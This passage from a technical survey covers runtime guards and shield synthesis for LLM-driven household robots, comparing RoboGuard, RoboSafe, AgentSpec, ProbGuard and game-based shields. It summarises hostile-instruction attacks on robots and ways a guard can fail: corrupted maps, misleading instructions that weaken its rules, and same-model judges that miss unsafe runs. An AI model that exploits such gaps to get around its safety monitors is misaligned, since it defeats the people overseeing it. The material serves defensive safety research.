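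On a real wheeled robot, the guard stopped all 35 attacks, every one of which had succeeded without it. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, but a guard that wrongly blocked one harmless task in five would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten.

The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks in simulated office buildings from 4.3% to 12.8%.

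A rule can also be added too late. When the map contains no people, RoboGuard writes no rule about colliding with them, and it adds one once the robot finds somebody. That works for collisions because the robot can still turn away. For KNIFE, the rule might be added only after the robot has left a knife on a low table and a toddler has walked in.

### Checks written during the run

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard where a vision-language model writes checks as short pieces of code while the robot works. The guard runs two kinds of check before each action.

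The first kind concerns the current scene. If there is a fork in the microwave, the guard blocks "turn on the microwave". To write such a check, the model uses the camera image and the three most similar cases in a memory, which starts with eight examples and grows with use. The guard saves a new check only if its code runs without errors, but that code can still be wrong. A check that looks for metal in the oven instead of the microwave could enter the memory and later serve as an example.

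The second kind concerns the order of actions. At the start of a task, the model reads the instruction and fills in three types of predicates, which correspond roughly to formulas from earlier sections.

| Predicate | What it requires | Similar formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | A required action has already happened | ¬start_microwave W remove_fork |
| Obligation | A corrective action follows within a set number of steps | G(light_stove → F[0,2] stove_off) |
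| Adjacency | The response is the very next action | G(cut → X knife_down) |

When the robot is about to violate one of these predicates, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan, such as switching off the stove, and the robot resumes where it left off. The prerequisite has the same weakness as the first formula for LID. A robot that takes out the fork and puts it back still satisfies the prerequisite because it removed the fork once, so only the check on the current scene can detect that the fork is back.

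The researchers tested the guard in the AI2-THOR simulator with three agent designs built on GPT-4o. The table gives averages over the three designs, and some of these averages were calculated from each design's separate results.

| Defense | Hazardous plans carried out | Safe plans on long tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| Safety rules in the agent's prompt | 74.9% | 9.3% | 39.1% |
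| Hand-written rules, enforced | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| A model that judges each action | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

The first and last columns should be read together, because a guard that blocked every action would score a perfect 0% in the first. The model that judges each action stopped nearly as many hazardous plans as RoboSafe, but it also prevented about three-quarters of the harmless tasks. RoboSafe reduced the completion of harmless tasks by only seven percentage points.

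RoboSafe performed much worse on long tasks, where the danger comes from the order of actions or from leaving something undone. It more than tripled the share of safe plans, but nearly two-thirds still failed the safety requirements. In a test of hostile instructions that covered only dangers in the current scene, agents carried out 5.2% of hazardous plans with RoboSafe and 86.9% without a guard.

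### Hand-written rules and predicted violations

The hand-written rules in the table use a language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for restricting what agents do. Each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions and a response. MICROWAVE could look like this:

```
rule @no_metal
trigger turn_on
check is_microwave metal_inside
enforce stop
end
```

Instead of stopping, the rule can prompt the user, have the language model reconsider, or run a fixed action such as taking the metal out. The rule language has no temporal operators, so RAW MEAT would need an added contamination condition, as it does in LogicGuard.

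Wang and colleagues report that their rules eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories of household task. In RoboSafe's comparison, a guard using the same rule language let through two-thirds of the hazardous plans. Both tests drew on SafeAgentBench, a collection of hazardous and harmless household instructions, so the gap probably reflects how well the people who wrote each set of rules anticipated the dangers in its test.

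A language model can also write AgentSpec rules. On household agents, rules written by OpenAI's o1 had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%. For every 100 dangerous cases, they would miss 29 and wrongly flag about three harmless ones.

All these guards intervene only when the agent proposes a forbidden action or is about to miss a deadline. ProbGuard, from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, can intervene earlier because it acts on the estimated probability of staying safe. It uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from each combination of propositions to the next.

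Here is a small example with made-up numbers. A robot must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes. When it is in the kitchen with the stove on, it next turns the stove off 70% of the time, which ends the danger, and leaves the room 30% of the time. After leaving, it returns in time in 80% of cases. If k is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and a is the probability once the robot is away, then

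k = 0.7 + 0.3a
a = 0.8k

which gives k ≈ 0.92 and a ≈ 0.74. With a threshold of 0.9, the guard does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as it walks out, up to ten minutes before the violation.

ProbGuard can respond by stopping the robot or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The ProbGuard paper compares the two responses on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on GPT-4o mini.

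| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four-fifths of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent was a better tradeoff, with about as many tasks completed as under the most lenient stopping rule and half as many unsafe runs. However, the agent can ignore a warning, so this setting doesn't enforce the rules.

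The probabilities are also rough. ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, while a formal guarantee on its accuracy would have required at least 530 for the household tasks. Even that guarantee would assume that the next step depends only on the propositions in the model. If the robot is more likely to leave the stove on when it has three errands to run, and no proposition records the errands, the estimate of the risk will be too low in those cases.

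### Stating a rule and enforcing it

Putting the rules in the agent's prompt is much simpler than building a guard. In the VirtualHome test, this raised the share of safe runs from 38% to 56% for the room rules and from 30% to 56% for the object rules, still far below what the guard achieved. When experts rewrote the rules to match the verified formulas, the shares were 54% and 62%, so ambiguous wording wasn't the main problem.

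The number of rules mattered more. On the Spot robot, the agent with rules in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. A home could easily have more than five rules, and an automaton checks each one just as reliably when there are many.

Those results come from a 2023 model, and newer ones follow written rules much better. Zhan and colleagues found that putting the rules into the prompt, either in English or as formulas, made plans safer for nearly all the models they tested, and formulas produced the most consistent gains. With formulas, 91.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's plans and 89.9% of GPT-5.5's were safe, which still leaves roughly one plan in ten unsafe. A program can use the same formulas to check each plan and send the unsafe ones back.

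Formulas have no such advantage for models that control a robot's movements directly. Peng and colleagues trained three of these models with instructions that omitted the safety rule, stated it in English, or gave it as a formula. The table shows the share of safe runs among those in which the robot touched a task object. In the jar tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it, and in the stacking tasks it must not drop or topple anything.

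| Task | Model | No rule | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | π0.5 | 61.0% | **73.5%** | 69.2% |
| Jar | GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | **64.0%** | 56.6% |
| Jar | SmolVLA | 30.3% | **41.6%** | 33.3% |
| Stack | π0.5 | **69.7%** | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack | GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | **40.5%** |
| Stack | SmolVLA | 22.2% | **24.6%** | 19.2% |

On the jar tasks, rules written in English added 11 to 13 percentage points for every model, and rules written as formulas added 3 to 8. One likely reason is that these models learned from instructions in ordinary language and had seen few formulas. On the stacking tasks, no format was best for all three models, and π0.5 did worse with either kind of rule than with none. The results for the two groups of tasks may differ partly because "close the jar first" names an action the robot can perform and "topple nothing" does not. The tasks also differ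 in length and difficulty.

Even in the best case, the robot broke the rule in more than a quarter of these runs. A guard could block the lifting movement until the jar is closed. But the method's replanning step would be harder to apply, because it needs an agent that can read why an action was blocked and find another way to do the task.

### Errors that the agent and the guard share

A guard outside the agent helps when the agent forgets a rule, reasons badly or follows a hostile instruction, because the guard's verdict doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. It helps much less when the agent and the guard are wrong about the same thing.

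Suppose the agent and the guard each overlook a fork in the microwave in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 1% of cases. If the same reflection in the camera image causes both mistakes, both miss it in 10% of cases, and the guard adds no protection. RoboGuard and its planner read the same map, and in the tests both used GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the guard needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would make it fail. Hiding the user's request from the rule-writing model doesn't protect against someone who can alter the map.

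RoboSafe's guard is more exposed to the user. According to the paper, the guard resists hostile instructions because it relies on what the robot observes and has done. However, it also uses the text of the instruction to search its memory and to derive its rules about the order of actions. A misleading instruction could therefore produce a weak set of rules, and the paper's test of hostile instructions did not cover this kind of danger.

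An experiment by Zhan and colleagues shows that using the same model to check an agent's behavior can add little safety. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had up to three rounds to improve its behavior in simulated homes. In one version, a formal checker told it which rule it had broken and where. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 judged the runs. The judge correctly labeled 95% of the safe runs but missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. The share of safe runs improved by 10.8% with the formal checker and 5.2% with the judge, while task completion improved by similar amounts.

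One task was to heat food in a microwave that already had a spoon in it. The agent took the spoon out in the second round with the formal checker, but left it there all three times with the judge. The experiment had no judge from a different model family, so it can't show how much of the problem came from a weakness the agent and judge shared. The checker also had an advantage it wouldn't have in a home, because it got the exact contents of the microwave from the simulator.

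Rules that a person has written and checked remove one source of shared error, because no model has to infer that metal in a microwave is dangerous. The guard must still detect the metal, and a separate sensor, such as a metal detector in the microwave door, would make it more independent than a second model given the same image would.

### When every action breaks a rule

Blocking an action is safe only if the robot has something safe to do instead. Suppose a robot has lifted a hot pan off the stove. Its rules are to keep hot pans off anything that can melt or burn, keep them at least a metre from children, and put them down within 60 seconds. After 59 seconds, the only free space on the worktop is a plastic chopping board, and a child is standing by the stove.

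| Option | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Put the pan on the chopping board | Keep hot pans off anything that can melt or burn |
| Return the pan to the stove | Keep hot pans a metre from children |
| Keep holding the pan | Put a hot pan down within 60 seconds |

A guard can block the robot from letting go of the pan and from moving it, but then the robot keeps holding it, which breaks the third rule a second later. Asking for a new plan doesn't help, since no plan satisfies all three rules. The Safety Chip handled contradictory rules by giving up the task, which works when the robot's hands are empty. An engineer could rank the rules in advance, so that the robot would melt the board rather than go near the child.

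It would be better to avoid the situation altogether. The robot's mistake was picking up the pan, but a guard that checks only one step ahead allowed this because it broke no rule. The guard should have blocked the action until a clear, heatproof place was within reach. That would have required checking further ahead, as a shield does.

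## Synthesizing a shield that looks ahead

An engineer can compute a shield that would have stopped the robot from picking up the hot pan by treating the robot's work as a game against its environment. The environment is everything the robot doesn't control, such as people, pets and appliances. At each step the environment makes a move and the robot responds with an action. The robot loses if the run ever violates a rule. The engineer assumes the environment may make the worst possible moves, because a robot that can win against those is also safe against ordinary ones.

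### Solving the game

The method that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* comes down to five steps:

1. Compile the rules into an automaton, as for a monitor.
2. Write a second automaton that models the home, including what can happen after each action.
3. Combine the two. Each state of the game pairs a state of the first automaton with a state of the second.
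4. Remove the states in which the run has violated a rule. Then remove every state where the environment has a move that leaves the robot only actions leading to removed states. Repeat until a round removes nothing.
5. In the states that are left, allow exactly those actions that lead to another state that is left.

Step 4 has a short formal version. Let W₀ be the set of states without a violation, and let δ(g, e, a) be the state that follows g when the environment makes move e and the robot takes action a. Each round computes

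Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every e there is an a with δ(g, e, a) in Wᵢ}

and the process ends when Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ. The final set is the winning region. From any state inside it, the robot has a safe answer to every move and stays inside, so it never runs out of safe actions. From any state outside it, the environment can force a violation. The shield therefore blocks an action only when the model gives it a reason to.

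One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a household hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nobody is drawing water. This limit follows from the rules and the model together and isn't written in any single rule.

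### How far the robot may walk from a lit burner

Suppose STOVE allows a lit burner to be left unattended for at most 10 steps. The robot is the only one watching the burner and can switch it off only at the stove. At each step, the robot can move one place away from the stove, stay where it is, or move one place closer.

If the robot walks k steps away from the stove and immediately walks back, the burner is unattended for k steps on the way out and k − 1 on the way back, since the last step brings the robot to the stove. The total is 2k − 1 steps. The rule allows the 9 unattended steps that result from walking five steps away, but not the 11 that result from walking six, so the shield forbids the sixth step away. A monitor would report the violation only at the eleventh unattended step. A guard that checks one step ahead would intervene at the tenth, when the robot is still two steps from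 the stove and every action breaks the rule.

The game gives the same answer without anyone working out the formula. A state consists of the robot's distance d from the stove and the number u of unattended steps so far. The robot can't be more than u steps away, so there are 55 states with an unattended burner and no violation yet, and the rounds remove 25 of them.

| Round | Unattended steps so far (u) | Distances removed (d) | States removed |
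|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 to 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 to 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 to 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 to 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | none | 0 |

The remaining states satisfy u + (d − 1) ≤ 10. This condition also covers a robot that delays, so a robot five steps away may wait for one step before it has to turn back.

So far we have assumed that nobody blocks the robot. If a person can block it, the answer depends on how long the blocking can last in the model.

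| Blocking allowed in the model | Longest unattended time | Furthest the robot may go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2k − 1 steps | 5 steps |
| Up to 2 steps per outing | 2k + 1 steps | 4 steps |
| Any number of steps | No limit | It must switch the burner off before leaving |

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's decision. A shield placed before the decision gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after it replaces the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. When the robot is five steps from the stove, the first shield offers "wait" and "step back". The second replaces a proposed sixth step away with one of these actions.

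A correcting shield works with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. But its replacement action may have little to do with what the agent was trying to do. To reduce this problem, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

The researchers tested both designs on agents that learn by trial and error. In one test, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, a rule much like STOVE. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the agents without a shield broke the rules during training, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. However, if a shield always corrects an agent's mistakes, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

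*Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Roderick Bloem and colleagues, proposed the earlier, correcting kind of shield, which deviates from a system's own choices for at most k steps after an error. Such a shield may not exist for any k, even if some controller could satisfy the rules. Suppose a robot may use either of two ovens but must keep to the same one all evening, and it tries to start both. The shield has to pick one. If it picks the left oven and the robot's planner keeps proposing the right one, the shield must override the planner for the rest of the evening.

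Later designs drop the fixed limit. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) describes two shields. One handles bursts of errors by making the smallest possible correction at each step, and the other minimizes the corrections over a chosen number of steps ahead.

### When no shield can exist

A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the modeled environment does. If the removal rounds delete the starting state, the specification is unrealizable and no shield can be built.

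Adding one harmless-looking rule can make it impossible for the robot to follow all its rules. Suppose only people can operate the burner, and the robot must reach the front door within eight steps of the bell ringing. The robot is standing at the stove, six steps from the door. If everyone leaves the kitchen with the burner lit and the bell rings, the robot must either miss the deadline or leave the burner unattended.

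In a large specification, the cause is harder to see. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for the shortest way in which the environment can force a violation. The simplest explanation is a fixed list of environment moves that works whatever the robot does, such as "leave the burner lit, ring the bell". With eᵢ for the environment's moves and aᵢ for the robot's actions, a solver looks for one by checking

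∃e₀, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁ ∀a₀, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁: the run violates a rule within k steps

Sometimes no fixed list works, because the environment has to react to the robot. The solver then checks a formula in which the quantifiers alternate:

∃e₀ ∀a₀ ∃e₁ ∀a₁ …: the run violates a rule within k steps

In the paper's example, a drone has to avoid obstacles in the wind. In one explanation, the modeled wind was too strong for any controller. In another, the wind pushed the drone one way and then, once the drone had recovered, pushed it harder the other way. Real wind doesn't reverse from one moment to the next, so the second explanation reveals a flaw in the model, and the engineer can rule out such reversals.

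Explanations of the second kind take a long time to compute. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster of two methods took a few seconds to prepare and then 8 to 14 seconds to search 100 steps ahead for a fixed list. Searching only 10 steps ahead with alternating quantifiers took 6 to 89 minutes.

Once engineers know the cause, they can restrict the environment in the model, as with the wind. For the doorbell, they could make the specification realizable by assuming that people never leave a lit burner, but real people may still leave one. They can also relax a requirement, though choosing which one can be a moral decision as well as a technical one. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) divides the requirements into hard ones, which the controller must satisfy, and soft safety rules, which it satisfies as far as possible. If STOVE is hard and the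 doorbell rule is soft, the robot watches the stove and answers the door when it can.

Testing can miss failures that the realizability check finds. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that keeps a wheeled robot from colliding with obstacles and from repeating an action in the same place too soon. With some settings, the shield ran out of safe actions in dozens or hundreds of 500 test episodes. With one setting, it never ran out during testing, but the check proved that it could. Zero failures in 500 episodes is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, so a robot that runs several times a day could still get stuck within a few months.

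### Shields over numbers

The STOVE game has discrete steps and a few dozen states, but distances, speeds and temperatures can take infinitely many values. Like STL, LTL modulo theories handles these values by using comparisons between numbers in place of atomic propositions. Each player then has infinitely many possible moves, which makes synthesis difficult.

A technique called Boolean abstraction makes the game finite again. It groups together all the environment moves that leave the robot the same options. Here is an example from Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues' paper, in which the environment sets x and the robot sets y:

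G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

The infinitely many values of x fall into three groups: below 2, exactly 2 and above 2. For each group, the abstraction records which comparisons the robot can make true together. An ordinary LTL program can then solve the game.

If x and y are whole numbers, the environment wins by playing x = 1 and then x = 2, because y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2. If fractions are allowed, the robot wins by always choosing y = 1.5. An engineer therefore has to know whether a dial clicks between settings or turns smoothly. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* (2023) contains a proof that a program can always determine which side wins if it can decide every statement of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …" in the chosen kind of arithmetic. Linear arithmetic on whole numbers and arithmetic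 on real numbers both meet this condition.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses the technique to build shields that return the safe number closest to the agent's choice. For HEATER, suppose a clothes horse stands 1.3 metres from a heater that is on. If the agent proposes that the robot push it 50 centimetres closer, the shield can shorten the push to 30 centimetres instead of cancelling it.

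The paper offers two versions. One follows a single winning strategy, which is quicker to compute but sometimes overrides safe actions. The other uses the whole winning region and interferes less.

Rules that compare a number with its own earlier value can make the problem undecidable, which means no program is guaranteed to finish the check. Kim and colleagues avoid this when the robot's current position and action determine its next position. Their shield also returns the closest safe action, but they list the time this takes as an open problem, so it may not suit a robot that must react within milliseconds.

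### A shield for a robot that takes spoken-style commands

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that follows commands in ordinary language, such as "trot slowly and turn left". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, turning direction and posture. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope and the battery level. The specification includes rules such as:

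- G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- G(battery < 2 → no jump)

Other rules span several steps, such as slowing down after a burst of high speed. The model of the environment also has rules. For example, the slope can change by at most 2 units per step, but the ground can turn slippery without warning.

The tests covered four versions of the robot with 120 scenarios each, and every scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time.

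| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that also gets explanations of the shield's corrections | 356 | 0 |

The shield averaged 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 milliseconds available. Translation took 3.58 milliseconds, far less than a call to a large hosted model usually takes. In a real robot, translation would probably be the bottleneck.

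The construction guarantees zero violations when the environment behaves as modeled, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. It doesn't show that the rules keep the robot upright. In a test with odd commands such as "show us how nervous you are", the paper reports an average of 26 instability events per version of the robot without the shield but gives no figure with it. The shield also slowed the robot by about a third in that test. Rodríguez and Sánchez have not yet tried it on a physical robot, where sensor noise and slipping feet could make conditions differ from the model.

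They could have synthesized a complete controller instead of a shield, but they argue that it would be too cautious, too large or based on too simple a model. A shield only has to exclude dangerous actions and can leave another program to work out how to cross the room.

### Accepting a small risk

If people can block a robot for any length of time, the strict shield for STOVE never lets it leave a lit burner. That seems excessive if people nearly always step aside. A probabilistic shield, like ProbGuard, acts on the risk of a violation instead.

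Suppose a person blocks the robot's way back with 10% probability at each step, independently of the other steps. If the robot turns round after k steps, it needs k successful moves within the next 11 − k steps.

| Steps away before turning round | Chance of violating STOVE |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 6 | 100% |

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of one percentage point, the robot may take the fourth step but not the fifth.

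Small risks add up, so a robot that walks four steps away ten times a day would violate STOVE about once every five weeks. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because someone who sits down in a doorway to tie a shoe blocks it for many steps in a row.

Könighofer and colleagues' main contribution is to compute the risks while the robot is working. Assessing every combination of state and action in advance becomes impractical as the environment grows. A robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the program can use that time to assess the next choice. The researchers demonstrated this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

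The program looks only a limited number of steps ahead, which isn't enough for some rules. When the robot is about to take its sixth step away from the stove, the violation is still six steps in the future, so a program that looked five steps ahead would not detect it.

### Likely futures instead of worst cases

Synthesis needs a model of what each action does, which is hard to write for robots that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to add some lookahead to the vision-language-action models that control such robots, without retraining them. The method targets "safe dead ends", actions that look harmless but leave the robot no chance of completing its task safely. The sixth step away from the stove is an example.

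In its simplest form, their ideal rule scores each action a as

score(a) = P(the model chooses a) × P(the robot then completes the task safely)

where the second probability assumes that the same model stays in control. Suppose the model favors pushing past a chair, with a probability of 60%, over going round it, with 30%. If the chance of finishing safely is 10% after pushing and 50% after going round, the scores are 0.06 and 0.15, and the robot should go round.

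Nobody can compute the second probability exactly while the robot is moving. Nguyen and colleagues' program, VICS-G, replaces it with a rough score based on recent events, such as failed moves and collisions. The program usually leaves the model's choice alone, but when the model is about to repeat a failed move, for example, the program compares up to 13 candidate actions and may substitute a better one.

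In six simulated settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost, which mostly reflects collisions and similar events, by 1.9% to 57.5%. The task completion rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. A simpler method based only on the safety of the next movement reduced the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but its completion rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower, so some of its apparent safety came from not finishing tasks.

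The score for future prospects contributed only part of this improvement. When the researchers switched off only that score, costs were higher in four of the six settings. In one of the other two, the score had increased both costs and violations. Another version, which simulates a few possible futures, raised the share of tasks completed without any violation from 27.9% to 30.2% in one setting, a difference of four episodes out of 172.

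VICS-G gives no formal guarantee of safety. The paper proves that the program picks a nearly ideal action if its scores are accurate enough and a suitable action is among the candidates, but nothing ensures that these conditions hold. The program can also leave a dead end unexamined because nothing has gone wrong yet. The robots still averaged between 0.3 and 7.8 violations per episode, depending on the setting. Even a perfectly accurate score would measure only how likely this particular model is to finish safely, while a shield's guarantee covers every move the modeled environment can make.

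### How large a home a shield can cover

In the worst case, synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, just as monitor size does. Household rules are short, so the number of people and objects in the model is likely to be the bigger problem.

Suppose the robot and two people can each stand in any of 100 places in a home, which makes a million combinations. Counting unattended steps for STOVE multiplies that number by 11, and tracking the deadline for OVEN multiplies it by 11 again, giving 121 million states. Adding a chair that can be in any of the 100 places brings the total to 12.1 billion.

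Monitors avoid this growth because each rule can have its own monitor. Shields for different rules can't always work separately, because each may allow only actions that another forbids. With the hot pan, a shield for the rule about children might have allowed only the chopping board, while a shield for the rule about things that melt might have allowed only the stove. The robot needs an action that all the shields allow, and checking whether it will always have one requires solving a single game for all the rules that interact.

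Leaving out details helps more than using faster computers. The basic STOVE game ignores the layout of the home and tracks only the distance to the stove and the number of unattended steps, so it has 56 states without a violation, including the one with the robot at the stove. Synthesis can also be practical with a large number of possible inputs, as SafeTap shows. Its 37 bits allow 137 billion combinations at every step, but its rules compare whole numbers such as speed and slope, so the synthesis program can treat most of the combinations alike.

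### When people don't follow the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the sensor readings are right and the home behaves as the model allows. If the environment makes a move that the model excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won and the shield allows every action from then on, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

Suppose the shield uses the version of STOVE in which people block the robot for at most two steps. The robot is four steps away from the stove when a child sits down in the doorway and blocks it for three steps. If the robot then goes straight back, it reaches the stove after exactly ten unattended steps and satisfies the rule. But the third blocked step has already violated the model's two-step limit, so the shield no longer stops the robot from going into the garden instead.

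An engineer can fix this by treating the excluded move as an alarm. The automaton for the home detects the move immediately, and a backup program can then send the robot straight to the stove and notify a resident. Könighofer and colleagues also describe earlier research in which a program updates its model during the run and periodically computes a new shield.

Other errors produce no such warning. A run in which oil catches fire after six unattended steps still fits the model and satisfies the rule. Gaps in sensor coverage can be just as hard to detect. Kim and colleagues tested their shield on an agent that received no distance readings and collided in 78% of its runs. With the full shield, which did receive those readings, the agent still collided in about 1% of runs. The researchers attribute these collisions to obstacles that the robot's distance sensors didn't fully cover, and suggest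 adding more sensors.

A more cautious model protects against some of these errors, but it restricts the robot. Suppose the model allows people to light the burner and walk out at any time, but never to block the robot. The robot then always has to stay within ten steps of the stove so that it can get there before the time runs out. If the model also allows people to block the robot for any length of time, the robot can never leave the stove.

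Changing the kitchen may work better than changing the model. If the robot can switch off the burner by radio, it can go anywhere. The guarantee then depends on the switch and the radio connection, which an engineer can test, instead of on predicting how people move.

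## Rules that resist formalization

A shield protects people only from dangers that its formulas describe. A radio switch makes STOVE easier to enforce, but no switch would help with CARE, because people disagree about what it means to carry something carefully. Several other rules are hard to turn into formulas for different reasons.

### Missing propositions and missing operators

Some rules are hard to formalize only because nobody can detect one of the propositions, or because people can't agree on what it means. LTL has the operators these rules need. In one sense, it can express any rule, because an engineer can write G ¬dangerous and define "dangerous" as whatever the rule forbids. That formula is correct, but it is useless until someone writes a program that computes "dangerous" from sensor readings.

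Other rules depend on more than what happened. Suppose that in each of two homes, a toddler plays on the kitchen floor for an hour. In the first home a knife lies on a low table, and in the second it lies on a high shelf. Neither toddler tries to get it. If the propositions record only events, such as child_touches_knife, both traces are { }, { }, { } and so on. Because the trace alone determines whether an LTL formula holds, every formula has the same truth value for both homes, although only the first home breaks KNIFE.

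Adding the proposition knife_reachable would make the traces differ. But to compute its value, a program needs a model of what the child might do, so the difficulty shifts from writing the formula to grounding the proposition.

| Kind of rule | Example | Best formula in LTL | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | CARE | G(hot_near_person → (lid_on ∧ slow)) | People disagree about what is careful |
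| Vague standard | BATH | G(child_in_bath → adult_within_reach) | No sensor measures attention |
| Open-ended hazard | Keep dangerous combinations of objects apart | G ¬(p ∧ q) for each listed pair | Nobody can complete the list |
| Exception | Stay with the pan while frying | G(frying → (person_present ∨ emergency)) | Nobody can list every emergency |
| Ability | KNIFE | G(child_home → ¬knife_reachable) | The rule depends on what the child could do |
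| Knowledge | Warn people before passing behind them with something hot | G(passing_behind → warned) | The rule depends on what the person knows |
| Degree of risk | Take no unnecessary risks | G(estimated_risk < limit) | The rule depends on probabilities and on alternatives |

### Vague standards: CARE and BATH

In the formula for CARE, hot_near_person could mean that the robot is carrying something hot within two metres of a person, and slow could mean at most 0.3 metres per second. A robot carrying a covered pot of soup at that speed satisfies the formula even if a toddler is chasing a ball across its path, where a careful person would stop. The formula also forbids handing an adult an open cup of tea, which most people would allow.

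An engineer can fix these two cases by requiring the robot to stop for children and allowing it to hand drinks to adults. For the remaining disagreements, residents could watch recordings and label each movement as careful or careless. The robot would avoid movements that everyone calls careless, make those that everyone calls careful, and ask about the rest. This respects the residents' views, but a robot in a busy kitchen might have to ask constantly.

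Tests of AI models often leave out such borderline cases. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of Google DeepMind tests of how well AI models understand physical danger. Five people answered the questions about each injury scenario, and the researchers removed scenarios on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model could do well on the remaining scenarios and still be unreliable on CARE.

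Formalizing BATH requires defining what counts as leaving a child alone. The table compares three possible requirements with CPSC's advice to stay within arm's reach, watch the child and keep off the phone.

| Situation | Adult in the room | Adult within arm's reach | Within reach and not using a phone | Follows CPSC's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A father kneels by the tub and watches | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | yes |
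| A mother sits by the tub and reads her phone | satisfied | satisfied | **violated** | no |
| A father stands in the doorway and reads his phone | unclear | **violated** | **violated** | no |
| A grandfather dozes beside the tub | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | no |

The parent in the doorway is an easy case once the engineer adopts CPSC's standard. The grandfather is harder because he meets every requirement that refers only to distance and phones. A camera could check that the adult looks at the child every few seconds, but people can look without paying attention. Many parents would also refuse to point a camera at their child's bath.

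A less intrusive monitor could use a sensor that detects only whether an adult is close to the tub. It could report that supervision is missing, but it could never confirm that someone is supervising.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A round glass bowl of water on a sunny windowsill can focus light onto a curtain and set it on fire. HEATER doesn't cover this, because a bowl of water isn't a heater. LTL could easily express a separate rule for it, but few people would foresee that the home needs one.

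There are too many combinations of household things to check by hand. ManipVerse, the catalogue described earlier, has 262 entries, which form 34,191 pairs and almost 3 million groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, and some are dangerous only in certain places or at certain times of day.

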